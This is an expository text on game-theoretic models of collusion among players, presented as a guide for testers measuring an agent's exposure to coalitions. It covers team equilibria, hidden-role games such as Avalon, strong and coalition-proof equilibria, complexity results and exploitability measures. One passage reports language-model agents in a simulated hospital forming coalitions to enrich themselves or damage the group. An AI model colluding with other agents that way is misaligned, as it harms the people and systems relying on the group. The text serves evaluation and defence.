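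The proof turns any coordinated plan into separate strategies. One attacker plays each action as often as the plan does, and the others choose evenly among the actions that the plan uses. Together they play each of the plan's combinations at least $1/m^{n-2}$ times as often as the plan does, and since no payoff is negative, the other combinations they produce can't reduce what they gain from these. A generalised matching game reaches the limit exactly. The attackers get 1 if all $n$ players, including the opponent, choose the same action, and 0 otherwise. On average, they get $1/m$ with a shared plan and $1/m^{n-1}$ without one. Four attackers with ten actions each would succeed one time in ten with a shared plan, but only one time in 10,000 without it.

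The restriction on payoffs matters because a ratio depends on where zero lies. In the signalling game the values were −1/2 and 0, whose ratio is uninformative. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they become 1/4 and 1/2, so coordination doubles the team's payoff.

For games with turns, Celli and Gatti express the cost in terms of $|L|$, the number of ways the game can end. With payoffs again between 0 and 1, they construct games that show how large the ratios can get:

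| Comparison of team values | Ratio reached in the examples | Team in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages against separate randomising | $\lvert L\rvert/2$ | Many attackers with two actions each, plus a spy |
| Plan before play against separate randomising | $\lvert L\rvert/4$ | Many attackers with two actions each |
| Private messages against plan before play | $\sqrt{\lvert L\rvert}$ | One attacker with many actions, plus a spy |

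The spy sees the opponent's move but can affect the game only by reporting it. If the opponent picks one of ten actions and the other attacker has to match it, the team always wins when the spy can talk and wins one time in ten when the spy can't. The game has $|L| = 100$ endings, so the ratio between the two win rates, 10, is the square root of $|L|$.

Typical games are much less extreme. In Basilico and colleagues' randomly generated three-player games, the average advantage of a shared plan settled at about 15% as the number of actions grew. Celli and Gatti found that private messages less than doubled the team's average payoff in random three-player games with about 2,000 endings, although in the worst case for games of that size they can multiply the payoff by more than 45. But random payoffs probably understate what colluders gain in games built around secrets or matching. In Basilico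 and colleagues' games modelled on price competition between firms, for example, coordination seemed to become more important as the number of available prices grew.

### When the agent doesn't know who is colluding

So far the agent has known which players were working together. In a hidden-role game, chance assigns players to an honest majority and a colluding minority, and only the colluders know who is who. Party games such as Mafia and Avalon work this way, as does a computer network in which an intruder controls some of the machines. The agent under test is one of the honest players and may have to cooperate with the others, so it can't protect itself simply by treating everyone as an enemy.

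*Hidden-Role Games* analyses such games by splitting each player into an honest version and a colluding version. The other players can see that a player acted, but not which version acted. If one person runs all the colluding accounts, a single player replaces all the colluding versions.

TMECor is the wrong model for the honest side, because honest players can't make a secret agreement with teammates they haven't identified yet. Even a little shared randomness can expose the colluders. Suppose two honest players and one colluder vote to elect a leader, and the honest side wins if the leader is honest. If the colluder imitates an honest player, the honest side can do no better than elect someone at random, so it wins two times in three. Now suppose one honest player has a card marked X, the other has a card marked Y, and all three players announce a mark. If the colluder claims X, the only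 player claiming Y must be honest, and vice versa. A colluder who claims neither is exposed, so the honest side now wins every time. A tester who accidentally gives honest agents distinguishable credentials like these cards could make the agent being tested look far safer than it is.

Carminati and colleagues therefore use a TME in which the honest players commit first and the colluders know their strategy. They also show that if the honest majority would certainly win a game with $n$ players and $k$ colluders when the roles are public, hiding the roles can reduce its chance of winning to $1/\binom{n}{k}$, but no lower. With five players and two colluders, this minimum is one in ten. The honest side's chance falls that low in a game where it has to name both colluders without any evidence.

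In Avalon, players choose people to send on missions, which colluders can sabotage, and the honest side needs three successes. The researchers computed its exact chance of winning under optimal play for several versions with two colluders:

| Version of Avalon | 5 players | 6 players |
|---|---|---|
| No special roles | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| One honest player ("Merlin") knows both colluders | 0.667 | 0.750 |
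| Merlin knows only one colluder | 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Merlin knows neither | 0.278 | 0.291 |

One well-informed honest player, Merlin, more than doubles the honest side's chances of winning. But the colluders also win if they correctly guess who Merlin is at the end, so a Merlin who knows nothing is worse for the honest side than no Merlin. A test that specifies only "unknown membership" is therefore too vague. It also has to specify whether anyone on the agent's side has partial information about the colluders.

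Hidden-role values average over a random assignment of roles, while Liu and colleagues' measure uses the worst coalition on the list. The average works when the tester can estimate how often each group colludes, but the worst case is safer when attackers can choose their own seats or partners.

### Matching the model to the situation

| Situation | What the colluders share | Model |
|---|---|---|
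| Patrols from different agencies with the same goal but no shared information | A goal | TME |
| Poker players who agree on signals and split their winnings, but can't talk at the table | A plan and the proceeds | TMECor |
| Copies of one program with no channel between them | A plan and a clock | TMECor |
| Bidders who meet before an auction and can't talk during it | A plan, and perhaps the profits | TMECor if they pool profits; otherwise a coalition with separate payoffs |
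| Poker players in contact by phone | Everything they see, and the proceeds | One player |
| One person operating several accounts | Everything | One player |
| Programs on a public channel that can encrypt messages | Everything they choose to send | One player if they share a payoff; otherwise a coalition with private messages |
| An intruder controlling unknown machines in a network | Everything, including who is compromised | Hidden-role game with a coordinated adversary |
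| Separate colluders hidden in a larger group | Each other's identities | Hidden-role game with an uncoordinated adversary |

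## Testing whether self-interested players would deviate together

Rival bidders who collude don't share a payoff, so each joins a deal only if it benefits them, and each may break it later. Game theorists have proposed several criteria for when such a deal makes a strategy profile unstable. The criteria differ on which members must gain and on whether a deal counts if its members would then cheat each other.

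### Strong Nash equilibrium

The oldest criterion is Robert Aumann's, from 1959. Suppose the players follow a profile $\sigma$, and a coalition $S$ switches to a joint strategy $\tau_S$ while everyone else carries on as before. Member $i$ then gains

$$g_i = u_i(\tau_S,\sigma_{-S}) - u_i(\sigma).$$

The profile is a strong Nash equilibrium if no coalition has a joint strategy that makes $g_i$ positive for every member. A single player counts as a coalition, so every strong Nash equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

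Many games have no strong Nash equilibrium, including the prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

From mutual cooperation, either player gains 0.4 by defecting. If only one player defects, the other gains 0.2 by defecting too. Neither player would abandon mutual defection on their own, but the pair can gain 0.4 each by switching to mutual cooperation together. Randomising doesn't help, because defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating whatever the other player does, so a player who sometimes cooperates can gain by always defecting. Liu and colleagues show that correlated strategies fail for the same reason.

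In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can never both gain, so every Nash equilibrium is strong. But Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015) proved in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* that games with a strong Nash equilibrium in which any player randomises have measure zero, so a game with randomly drawn payoffs would almost never have one. Poker's payoffs aren't random, so the theorem doesn't rule out such an equilibrium in a particular poker game. Still, a tester shouldn't expect to find a strong Nash equilibrium in a multiplayer game that rewards bluffing.

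### Which members have to gain

Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, give an example with three pirates and 300 coins. Each pirate cooperates or defects. If exactly two defect, they take 150 coins each and leave the third with nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets 100. Universal cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, because a pirate who defects alone still gets 100. It isn't a strong Nash equilibrium, because any two pirates can gain 50 coins each by defecting together.

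If the senior mutineer takes 200 coins and the junior one takes 100, the junior pirate no longer gains anything, so cooperation becomes a strong Nash equilibrium. But the junior pirate also has no reason to refuse. A stricter criterion, which Braggion and colleagues call "super strong", therefore requires that no group has a joint strategy that benefits at least one member and harms none. Cooperation fails this test with a 200–100 split but passes with a 210–90 split, because the junior pirate would then lose 10 coins.

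Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) set a stricter condition in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*. They call a profile k-resilient if no coalition of at most $k$ players has a joint strategy that makes $g_i$ positive for *any* member. With the 210–90 split, the senior pirate gains 110, so cooperation isn't 2-resilient, even though the junior pirate loses. Abraham and colleagues count such cases because one player may have hijacked other nodes in a network, be able to threaten the other members, or gain enough to pay them for their help.

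This standard is very demanding because a profile fails 2-resilience whenever one player can help another, however much the helper loses. In multiplayer poker, a player can usually help someone else by folding a winning hand, so hardly any profile will pass. The lecture slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* say that $k$-resilient equilibria generally don't exist for $k > 1$.

Some carefully designed protocols do meet the standard. Abraham and colleagues study players who each hold one share of a secret that any $m$ shares can reconstruct. A trusted mediator hands out fresh shares in every round. The shares encode the real secret with probability $\alpha$ and a dummy otherwise, and the players can't tell which until they pool them. A player who withholds a share to learn the secret without the others succeeds only in a real round. In a dummy round the others notice, the protocol stops, and nobody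 learns the secret. Suppose a player values everybody knowing the secret at 1, the best outcome from cheating at 2, and nobody knowing it at 0. Cheating then gives the player at most $2\alpha$ on average, so the player gains nothing by cheating if $\alpha \le 1/2$. The protocol resists every coalition with fewer than $m$ members, and Abraham and colleagues also show how the players can replace the mediator with messages to each other.

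### Deals that have to hold together

Geffner and Tennenholtz then give the pirates a third action, Betray, which matters only when exactly two pirates fail to cooperate. If one betrays and the other defects, the betrayer takes all 300 coins. If both betray, the third pirate takes everything. Two pirates can still gain 50 coins each by defecting together, so cooperation isn't a strong Nash equilibrium. But each could double their 150 coins by betraying the other, so neither has much reason to trust the deal.

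A semi-strong Nash equilibrium discounts deals like this one. A joint strategy counts against the profile only if every member gains and the strategy also satisfies

$$u_i(\tau_S,\sigma_{-S}) \ \ge\ u_i(\tau_i',\tau_{S\setminus\{i\}},\sigma_{-S}) \quad \text{for every } i \in S \text{ and every } \tau_i'.$$

This means no member can gain by changing strategy alone while the rest of the coalition sticks to the deal. No deal between two pirates satisfies both conditions, so cooperation is semi-strong in the game with Betray.

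Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, had already proposed a more thorough version, which also considers whether a smaller group within the coalition would break the deal. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, define it in terms of "self-enforcing" deviations, starting with single players:

1. Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing.
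2. A deviation by two players is self-enforcing if neither can gain by a further change alone.
3. A deviation by three players is self-enforcing if no member can gain by a further change alone, and no two members have a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits both.
4. For a larger coalition, no smaller group of its members may have a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits the whole group.

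A strategy profile is coalition-proof if no coalition, including the one containing all players, has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits every member. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof because each player would have a reason to break a deal to cooperate.

The semi-strong and coalition-proof conditions are the same for pairs but can differ for three or more deviators. A trio might have a deal that no member would abandon alone, but that two of them could profit from abandoning to make their own deal without the third. The trio's deal still rules out a semi-strong equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out a coalition-proof one if the pair's deal would hold. Every semi-strong equilibrium is therefore coalition-proof, but a coalition-proof equilibrium may not be semi-strong.

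Here is how universal cooperation fares in the four versions of the pirate game:

| What two mutineers get | Strong | Strict | Semi-strong | Coalition-proof | 2-resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 each | No | No | No | No | No |
| 200 and 100 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 210 and 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 150 each, but either can betray the other | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### A game with no coalition-proof equilibrium

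If players can correlate their strategies, two-player games always have a coalition-proof equilibrium, but three-player games may have none. Moreno and Wooders borrow a counterexample from Einy and Peleg that amounts to a game of choosing partners, in which each player names one of the other two. If no two players name each other, nobody gets anything. If two do, they share five coins as follows.

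| Partners | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Players 1 and 2 start as partners. Player 2 would get 3 coins instead of 2 by joining player 3, who has nothing, so those two pair up. Player 3 can then get 3 instead of 2 by joining player 1, who now has nothing. Then player 1 can do better with player 2, and the cycle starts again.

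Each of these deals is self-enforcing. Once players 2 and 3 have named each other, player 2 gets 3 coins, the most anyone can get. Player 3 would prefer to share with player 1, but player 1 is still naming player 2, so player 3 would get nothing by switching alone.

Randomising doesn't break the cycle. Suppose player 1 is the worst off in any given equilibrium. The players share at most five coins, so player 1 averages at most 5/3. Players 1 and 3 can agree to name each other, which gives them 2 and 3. Player 3 gains as well, because a player 3 who already averaged 3 would always be partnered with player 1, and then player 2 would be the worst off. If player 1 broke the agreement and named player 2, player 1 would average 3 times the probability that player 2 names player 1. Player 1 could have done the same in the original equilibrium, so this average can't exceed 5/3, which is less than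 the 2 from keeping the agreement. The players' positions are symmetric, so the argument works whichever player is worst off, and it also covers correlated equilibria.

The definition only allows further deviations by members of the deviating coalition. It therefore leaves out the case where player 3 would leave player 2 if player 1 agreed to switch as well, because player 1 isn't a member. Players who expect to lose their new partner to an outsider might not make the first deal.

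Whether a stable profile exists can also depend on how the players communicate. Moreno and Wooders find that a version of the three-penny game has no coalition-proof equilibrium if everyone randomises separately. But if the two attackers both follow one shared coin toss while the agent tosses its own coin, no coalition can gain by deviating.

Communication can also break a stable profile. In another of their examples, two firms choose whether to enter a market. If both enter, each loses 2. If only one enters, it earns 1 and the other loses 1. If neither enters, both get 0. When each firm enters with probability 1/2, each averages −1/2, and the profile is coalition-proof as long as the firms can't coordinate. But suppose they first announce their intentions publicly, each saying "enter" with probability 3/4. If exactly one says "enter", both do as they announced, and otherwise they randomise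 as before. This raises each firm's average to −5/16, and neither can gain by deviating alone. A tester who leaves out a public channel could therefore pass a profile that real players would abandon.

### How hard it is to check

Checking a given profile can be much easier than finding out whether a stable one exists. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2017), in *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium*, describe an algorithm that decides whether a profile is a strong Nash equilibrium. For each coalition, it searches for a joint strategy that benefits every member. It runs in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed and all payoffs and probabilities are rational numbers.

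The search for joint deviations has to include randomised strategies. Suppose two players get 1 each and can deviate to outcomes that pay one of them 5 and the other 0. No single outcome benefits both, but by randomising they can both average 2.5. Gatti and colleagues keep the search finite by showing that no member of a coalition needs to mix more actions than the coalition has members. Even if a check takes polynomial time for a fixed number of players, it can be impractical. Five players with ten actions each have about a trillion ways to choose which five actions each of them mixes.

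Deciding whether a two-player game has a strong Nash equilibrium is NP-complete. However, Braggion and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in expected polynomial time, even for the hard cases, after small random changes to the payoffs.

For three or more players, Gatti and colleagues inferred from their fast check that the existence problem was also in NP. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, found the flaw in that inference. The fast check needs probabilities that can be written out in a manageable number of digits, but a game's only strong Nash equilibrium may use irrational probabilities, or fractions with exponentially many digits. Berthelsen and Hansen proved that the existence problem is complete for $\exists\mathbb{R}$, the class of problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial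 equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class contains NP and may be larger. They left three-player zero-sum games open, but a later compendium, *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), lists the same result for them.

*Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello, 2011) shows that if players can't randomise, the difficulty of finding a strong Nash equilibrium depends on how the game is described. With a complete payoff table, a computer can look for one using very little memory. But the table grows exponentially with the number of players, while a short program that computes the payoffs may describe the same game.

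| Question about strong Nash equilibrium | Conditions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is this profile one? | Fixed number of players; rational payoffs and probabilities | Polynomial time |
| Does one exist? | Two players | NP-complete |
| Does one exist? | Fixed number of players, at least three | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete |
| Does one exist without randomising? | Complete payoff table | Logarithmic memory |
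| Does one exist without randomising? | A program computes the payoffs | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Does one exist without randomising? | Each player has a payoff table covering only the players who affect them; these dependencies form no cycles | NP-complete, but polynomial time to check a given profile |

Kapron and Samieefar (2024) have a more encouraging result in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*. They show that, for a fixed maximum coalition size, finding an approximate k-resilient, strong or coalition-proof equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which puts it in the same class as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The result requires every payoff to be a concave function of any group of players' strategies taken together. The three-penny game violates this condition. Against a fair coin, the attackers earn less by tossing separate coins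 than by both playing heads or both playing tails. Tossing separate coins is the midpoint between those two strategies, and a concave function can't be lower at the midpoint than at both ends.

### Which criterion fits which threat

Moreno and Wooders consider strong Nash equilibrium too strong because it rejects outcomes because of deals that the deviating players would break. In the prisoner's dilemma, it rules out mutual defection because the players could promise each other to cooperate, though neither has any reason to keep that promise. Coalition-proofness avoids this problem, but Bernheim and colleagues designed it for players who can talk freely and can't make binding commitments.

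That assumption may suit rival firms with no enforceable contract, but it fails for programs under one owner. An owner who runs both players in the prisoner's dilemma can make them cooperate and raise their total from 0.4 to 1.2. Neither program will defect unless the owner changes it. Likewise, an owner of two pirates can collect 300 coins instead of 200, and the Betray action makes no difference. The original profiles in both games are coalition-proof, so a tester using that criterion would miss both deals.

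Separate owners may be able to bind their programs too. Geffner and Tennenholtz cite earlier work by Tennenholtz on programs that can read each other's source code before they act. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, for example if each program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. For agents like these, strong Nash equilibrium is the safer criterion, even though it looks too strict for human players.

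Geffner and Tennenholtz's main result is that a designer can make any Nash equilibrium semi-strong by adding actions that reward players for exposing deviators, provided that the payoffs are bounded. These rewards work only if the colluders have separate interests. Two programs that pay into the same account gain nothing by informing on each other if the reward is smaller than what they earn by colluding.

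These criteria all measure the deviators' gains, not harm to the agent under test. A deviation can benefit everybody, as when both players abandon mutual defection. A tester should therefore leave the agent out of the permitted coalitions and record its losses separately. Even a k-resilient profile may be vulnerable to attackers who will accept losses to do damage.

| Threat | Suitable criterion |
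|---|---|
| Separate owners who can talk but can't enforce a deal | Coalition-proof |
| The same, if members might cheat alone but wouldn't organise a second deal | Semi-strong |
| Separate owners who can enforce a deal but can't pay each other | Strong Nash, up to the largest plausible coalition |
| The same, if members will help whenever it costs them nothing | Strict version of strong Nash |
| Members who can pay each other | No coalition can raise its total payoff |
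| One owner who pools the winnings | Treat the coalition as a team |
| A player who has hijacked or threatened others and cares only about their own payoff | k-resilience |

The criterion for coalitions whose members can pay each other is less strict than k-resilience. If a joint move by two players lowers one player's payoff by 5 and raises the other's by 1, the profile isn't 2-resilient, but no side payment could make the move worthwhile for both. Every criterion is pass/fail, so a profile that lets a coalition gain 0.01 fails just as one that lets it gain 100 does. When no profile passes, a designer can look for the one that lets coalitions gain the least.

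## Putting a number on exposure to coalitions

A tester can measure exposure to coalitions by how much a coalition gains by deviating from a strategy profile, or by how much an agent with a fixed strategy loses to the coalition. In two-player zero-sum games, the two measures are linked because, as *Correlated optimin* (2026) notes, a deviation is profitable exactly when it lowers the other player's payoff. With three or more players, one measure can be zero while the other is large.

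### What a coalition gains

Liu and colleagues define the coalition exploitability of a profile $\pi$ as

$$\max_{S\in\mathcal{S}}\ \max_{\hat a_S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[u_i(\hat a_S,a_{-S})-u_i(a)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the list of permitted coalitions, $a$ is a combination of actions drawn from the profile, and $\hat a_S$ is the joint action that coalition $S$ plays instead. Each coalition's gain is the most it can raise its members' total payoff by changing their joint action while everyone else plays as before, divided by the number of members. The score is the largest such gain across the coalitions on the list. If the list contains only single players, the score is the ordinary maximum unilateral gain.

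In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection scores 0 when players can deviate only individually and 0.4 when they can also deviate together. Mutual cooperation scores 0.4 in both cases.

Now suppose a shared coin toss decides which player cooperates and which defects. Each player averages 0.5. A player who ignores the toss and always defects gets a payoff of 1 half the time and 0.2 the other half, for an average of 0.6. If both players always cooperate, they also get 0.6 each. The gain is 0.1 either way, so this profile scores 0.1 whether or not the pair is on the list.

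No profile has a lower coalition exploitability, as these gains show:

| Outcome under the profile | Gain from defecting alone, averaged over the two players | Gain per player if both switch to cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0 |
| Only one cooperates | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0.4 |

Every profile is a mixture of these rows. The two gains in each row add up to at least 0.2, so in any mixture at least one of the two average gains is 0.1 or more. Without the shared coin, the players have to randomise separately, and the best they can do is each cooperate half the time, which scores 0.15.

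Liu and colleagues call a profile with the lowest possible score a minimum average-strong equilibrium (MASE). Unlike a strong Nash or coalition-proof equilibrium, a MASE always exists in a finite game, because some profile must have the lowest score. But it isn't always stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can still gain 0.1 by leaving it.

The formula also assumes that deviators choose their new actions before they see any shared signal. Suppose both players in matching pennies copy one coin toss, so that Odd loses 1 every round. Odd would break even on average by ignoring the toss and always playing heads, and the formula counts this as a gain of 1. But if Odd looked at the toss first and played the opposite, it would win every round, a gain of 2. If colluders can see a signal that the other players follow, a tester should let them use it.

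### Finding the least exposed profile

Liu and colleagues compute a MASE using a zero-sum game between two imaginary players, a "correlator" that chooses the profile and a "deviator" that chooses a coalition and its joint action. The deviator's payoff is the coalition's average gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the deviator's best strategy is to move the pair to mutual cooperation half the time and to make each player defect alone a quarter of the time. The expected gain is then the average of the two gains in each row of the table, which is 0.2, 0.1 or 0.2. The correlator does best by choosing outcomes in which only one player cooperates.

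For small games, a linear program solves this directly. It has one variable for every combination of actions, so 30 players with two actions each need about a billion variables. Liu and colleagues avoid storing them all by having the correlator and deviator play repeatedly. In each round, each picks the choice that would have done best against the other's past choices, after adding random noise. The correlator's average play approaches a MASE, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds.

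Each round still requires a search through the combinations of actions, and its difficulty depends on how the players affect each other. Draw a graph with a point for each player, and join two players if both can affect the same player's payoff. The graph's treewidth measures how far it is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a graph that joins all $N$ players to each other has treewidth $N-1$. With low treewidth, the algorithm can split the game into small overlapping groups, solve each group, and fit the answers together. If each player has at most $A$ actions, the work per round grows with

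$$|\mathcal{S}|\cdot A^{\text{treewidth}+1}.$$

If the strong exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, is true, no algorithm can replace $A$ with a smaller base. The length of the coalition list also matters. Thirty players can form about a billion coalitions, but only 435 of these are pairs.

When an agent negotiates separately with 30 buyers, the treewidth is 30 because every buyer affects the agent's payoff. Liu and colleagues reduce the treewidth to 2 by adding a dummy player for each side of each negotiation, who makes no choices and receives that side's payoff. This doesn't help with a poker pot that every player can affect at once. The method also needs a list of each player's complete strategies, which is far too long to write out for poker.

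### Experiments with learning algorithms

Liu and colleagues compared their algorithm with four standard learning rules, which each player ran independently. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard rules all led to mutual defection, with a total payoff of 0.4. Their algorithm reached the shared-coin profile, with a total payoff of 1.

The stag hunt is a clearer example of what unilateral exploitability misses. Two hunters get 1 each if both hunt a stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0.1 and the other gets 0.8. Hunting a stag together and hunting hares are both Nash equilibria, so both have a unilateral exploitability of zero. But the coalition exploitability is 0 for hunting the stag and 0.5 for hunting hares. Under all four standard rules, the players ended up hunting hares. Three of the rules start with each player choosing at random, and against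 a random partner, hunting hares earns 0.65 on average and hunting a stag earns 0.55.

In games with random payoffs, where any group could deviate, the standard learning rules again scored much worse than the minimum. Liu and colleagues also searched the profiles that no single player could gain by abandoning in advance, and the lowest coalition exploitability among them was close to the MASE's. So these games have profiles that resist single players and do nearly as well as possible against coalitions, but the standard rules don't find them.

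Larger tests used random polymatrix games, some with 30 players, and allowed coalitions of at most two. The standard rules' coalition exploitability rose as the games grew. Part of the increase may come from the measure, since a larger game has more pairs and the score depends on the worst one. The tests provide little evidence about coalitions of three or more.

Liu and colleagues shortened these calculations by skipping pairs of players who don't affect each other's payoffs. Such a pair's average gain can't exceed the larger of their separate gains. The shortcut is unsafe for measuring harm to an agent, because two attackers who don't affect each other's payoffs may still do more damage together.

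### Combining the members' gains

The average is only one way to combine the members' gains. The three pirates from the previous section each get 100 coins if they cooperate, and two of them can mutiny. The table compares four ways of combining the mutineers' gains. The weighted average counts the junior mutineer three times as much as the senior one.

| What two mutineers get | Average gain | Weighted average | Largest gain | Smallest gain | Third pirate's loss |
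|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 200 and 100 | 50 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 210 and 90 | 50 | 20 | 110 | −10 | 100 |

The average gain is the same in all three cases because it ignores how the mutineers divide the coins. Ignoring the division makes sense if they can pay each other. But ranking coalitions by average gain can give a different order from ranking them by total gain. A pair who gain 1 each have a higher average than a group of five who gain 0.6 each, but the group gains more in total. A tester who cares about the total can give each member a weight of 1 instead of 1 divided by the coalition's size.

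The largest gain among a coalition's members is the numerical counterpart of k-resilience, and the smallest gain is the counterpart of strong Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues' algorithm can minimise the average, weighted average or largest gain. To minimise the largest gain, the algorithm also lets the deviator choose which member's gain to count.

Minimising the smallest gain is much harder. Liu and colleagues prove that even approximating the minimum to within $1/N^2$ is NP-hard, in games where a linear program could minimise the average gain efficiently. The problem is harder because two players are now trying to keep the deviator's payoff low. The correlator chooses the profile, and an imaginary third player chooses which coalition member's gain to count. These two can't coordinate their random choices, just like the attackers in a TME, who randomise separately.

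The proof uses the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. The correlator and the third player each name a region and a colour, and the deviator tries to guess one of the regions. If a valid colouring exists, the two can use it and never contradict each other, so the deviator can only guess. If none exists, they sometimes contradict each other, which raises the deviator's payoff. Anyone who could approximate the minimum accurately enough could therefore tell whether the map has a valid colouring.

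This result is about finding the best profile. A tester who already has a profile can use an ordinary linear program to find the gain that a given coalition can guarantee all its members.

The choice of measure can change how exposed a system appears. *Approximate Strong Equilibrium in Job Scheduling Games* (Feldman and Tamir, 2014) studies jobs that choose machines, where each job's cost is the total load on its machine. In one Nash equilibrium, two jobs of length 5 share a machine, and each of two other machines has a job of length 2 and a job of length 3. If the 5s and the 2s swap places, all four cut their costs by 20%, the 5s from 10 to 8 and the 2s from 5 to 4. The jobs of length 3 don't move, but their costs rise by 60%, from 5 to 8.

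Feldman and Tamir prove that this is the worst case by one measure. In any Nash equilibrium on three machines, a coalition can't cut every member's cost by a factor of more than 5/4. But there is no limit on how much a single member can benefit. Outsiders' costs can nearly double, but no more. A tester could truthfully describe the same equilibria as almost stable or extremely unstable, depending on the measure.

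### What a fixed agent loses

None of the measures of gain gives the loss to a particular agent. The exploitability of a single strategy does, but it needs a two-player zero-sum game. A tester can create one by treating the coalition as one opponent whose only aim is to lower the agent's payoff. If $\tau_C$ is the coalition's joint strategy, the excess loss of an agent that plays $\sigma_A$ is

$$\max_{\sigma_A'}\min_{\tau_C}u_A(\sigma_A',\tau_C)\;-\;\min_{\tau_C}u_A(\sigma_A,\tau_C).$$

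The first term is the best payoff that any strategy could guarantee against the coalition. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) calls this the player's minimax value and the coalition's strategy a punishment strategy. The second term is the worst payoff that the coalition can force on this particular agent. If some players are outside the coalition, the tester has to use the same fixed strategies for them in both terms.

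In the three-penny game, an agent that tosses a fair coin loses only the unavoidable 1/2, so its excess loss is 0. An agent that always plays heads loses 1, which gives it an excess loss of 1/2. In general, an agent that plays heads with probability $z$ has an excess loss of $|z-\tfrac12|$.

Both terms must also assume the same communication between attackers. In the earlier game where a spy sees which of ten actions the agent picks, every agent loses 1 if the spy can tell the other attacker what it saw. If the spy can't, an agent that picks at random loses only 0.1, which is the best possible result. The random agent therefore has no excess loss in either case. But a tester who let the attackers talk and used the no-talking benchmark would report an excess loss of 0.9.

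Research on team games often reports a number for the whole strategy profile instead. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) adds up what each side would earn if it coordinated its best response to the other. In a zero-sum game, this sum equals the agent's excess loss plus the amount by which the attackers' strategy falls short of their best guarantee. If all three players toss separate coins in the three-penny game, the sum is 1/4, all of it due to the attackers' failure to coordinate.

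### How each number misleads

Coalition exploitability depends on what the colluders are doing already. Suppose the attackers in the three-penny game split their winnings evenly, and the list of permitted coalitions leaves out the agent:

| Profile | Coalition exploitability | Agent's excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| All three toss separate coins | 1/8 | 0 |
| All three always play heads | 0 | 1/2 |

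When all three players toss coins, the agent is playing as safely as it can, but the attackers can still gain by coordinating. When all three play heads, the attackers have nothing left to gain because they already win every round. A tester who looked only at coalition exploitability would therefore prefer the second profile, even though the agent always loses under it.

A coalition can also gain without hurting anyone. In another of Liu and colleagues' games, three drivers choose between two roads. The slow road is always worth 0.25. The fast road is worth 1 to a lone driver, 0.5 each to two drivers and nothing to three. If two drivers take the fast road, nobody can gain by switching alone. But if one of the two moves to the slow road, the pair's combined payoff rises from 1 to 1.25, and the driver who stays can compensate the one who moves. This counts as a gain of 0.125 per member in coalition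 exploitability, although the third driver, who is on the slow road, gets 0.25 either way.

The reverse happens in a bargaining game from *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. Everyone gets 2 if they all stay at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. No coalition can gain by leaving, so coalition exploitability is zero, yet a single departure lowers every remaining player's payoff by 2. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) limits such damage directly by calling a profile $(t,r)$-immune if no deviation by $t$ players lowers any other player's payoff by more than $r$. The profile in which everyone stays is $(1,r)$-immune only if $r$ is at least 2.

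Excess loss also has a problem in this game, because it favors leaving even though staying earns twice as much if the others stay too. An agent that always leaves is sure of 1, so its excess loss is zero, while an agent that stays might get nothing, so its excess loss is 1. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) objects that planning for the worst case assumes opponents will hurt themselves to hurt the agent, which leads to very conservative play. The paper instead assumes that opponents act rationally with a specified probability and arbitrarily otherwise. If the others all stay with probability $p$ and somebody leaves otherwise, staying earns $2p$ on average, so it beats leaving when $p$ is above one half.

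Experiments with language models also show that a coalition can gain without much harm to the group. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a group of agents fell short of its best joint result and, separately, whether coalition members did better than outsiders. In a simulated hospital, some coalitions included the agent that controlled shared resources. When these coalitions tried to enrich themselves, they usually gained an advantage over the outsiders, but the group's shortfall stayed at 0.04–0.09 on a normalised scale, about the same as without collusion. When they tried to damage the group, whatever the effect on themselves, the shortfall rose to 0.16–0.3. A tester who measured only the group's shortfall would have missed the self-enriching coalitions.

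### What to report

A tester should report the coalition's gain and the agent's loss together, along with the assumptions behind them. *Regulation of off-network pricing in a nonneutral network* (2012), a study of collusion between an internet provider and a content company, uses a similar pair of figures. It compares total payoffs before and after collusion, separately for the colluders and for everyone else.

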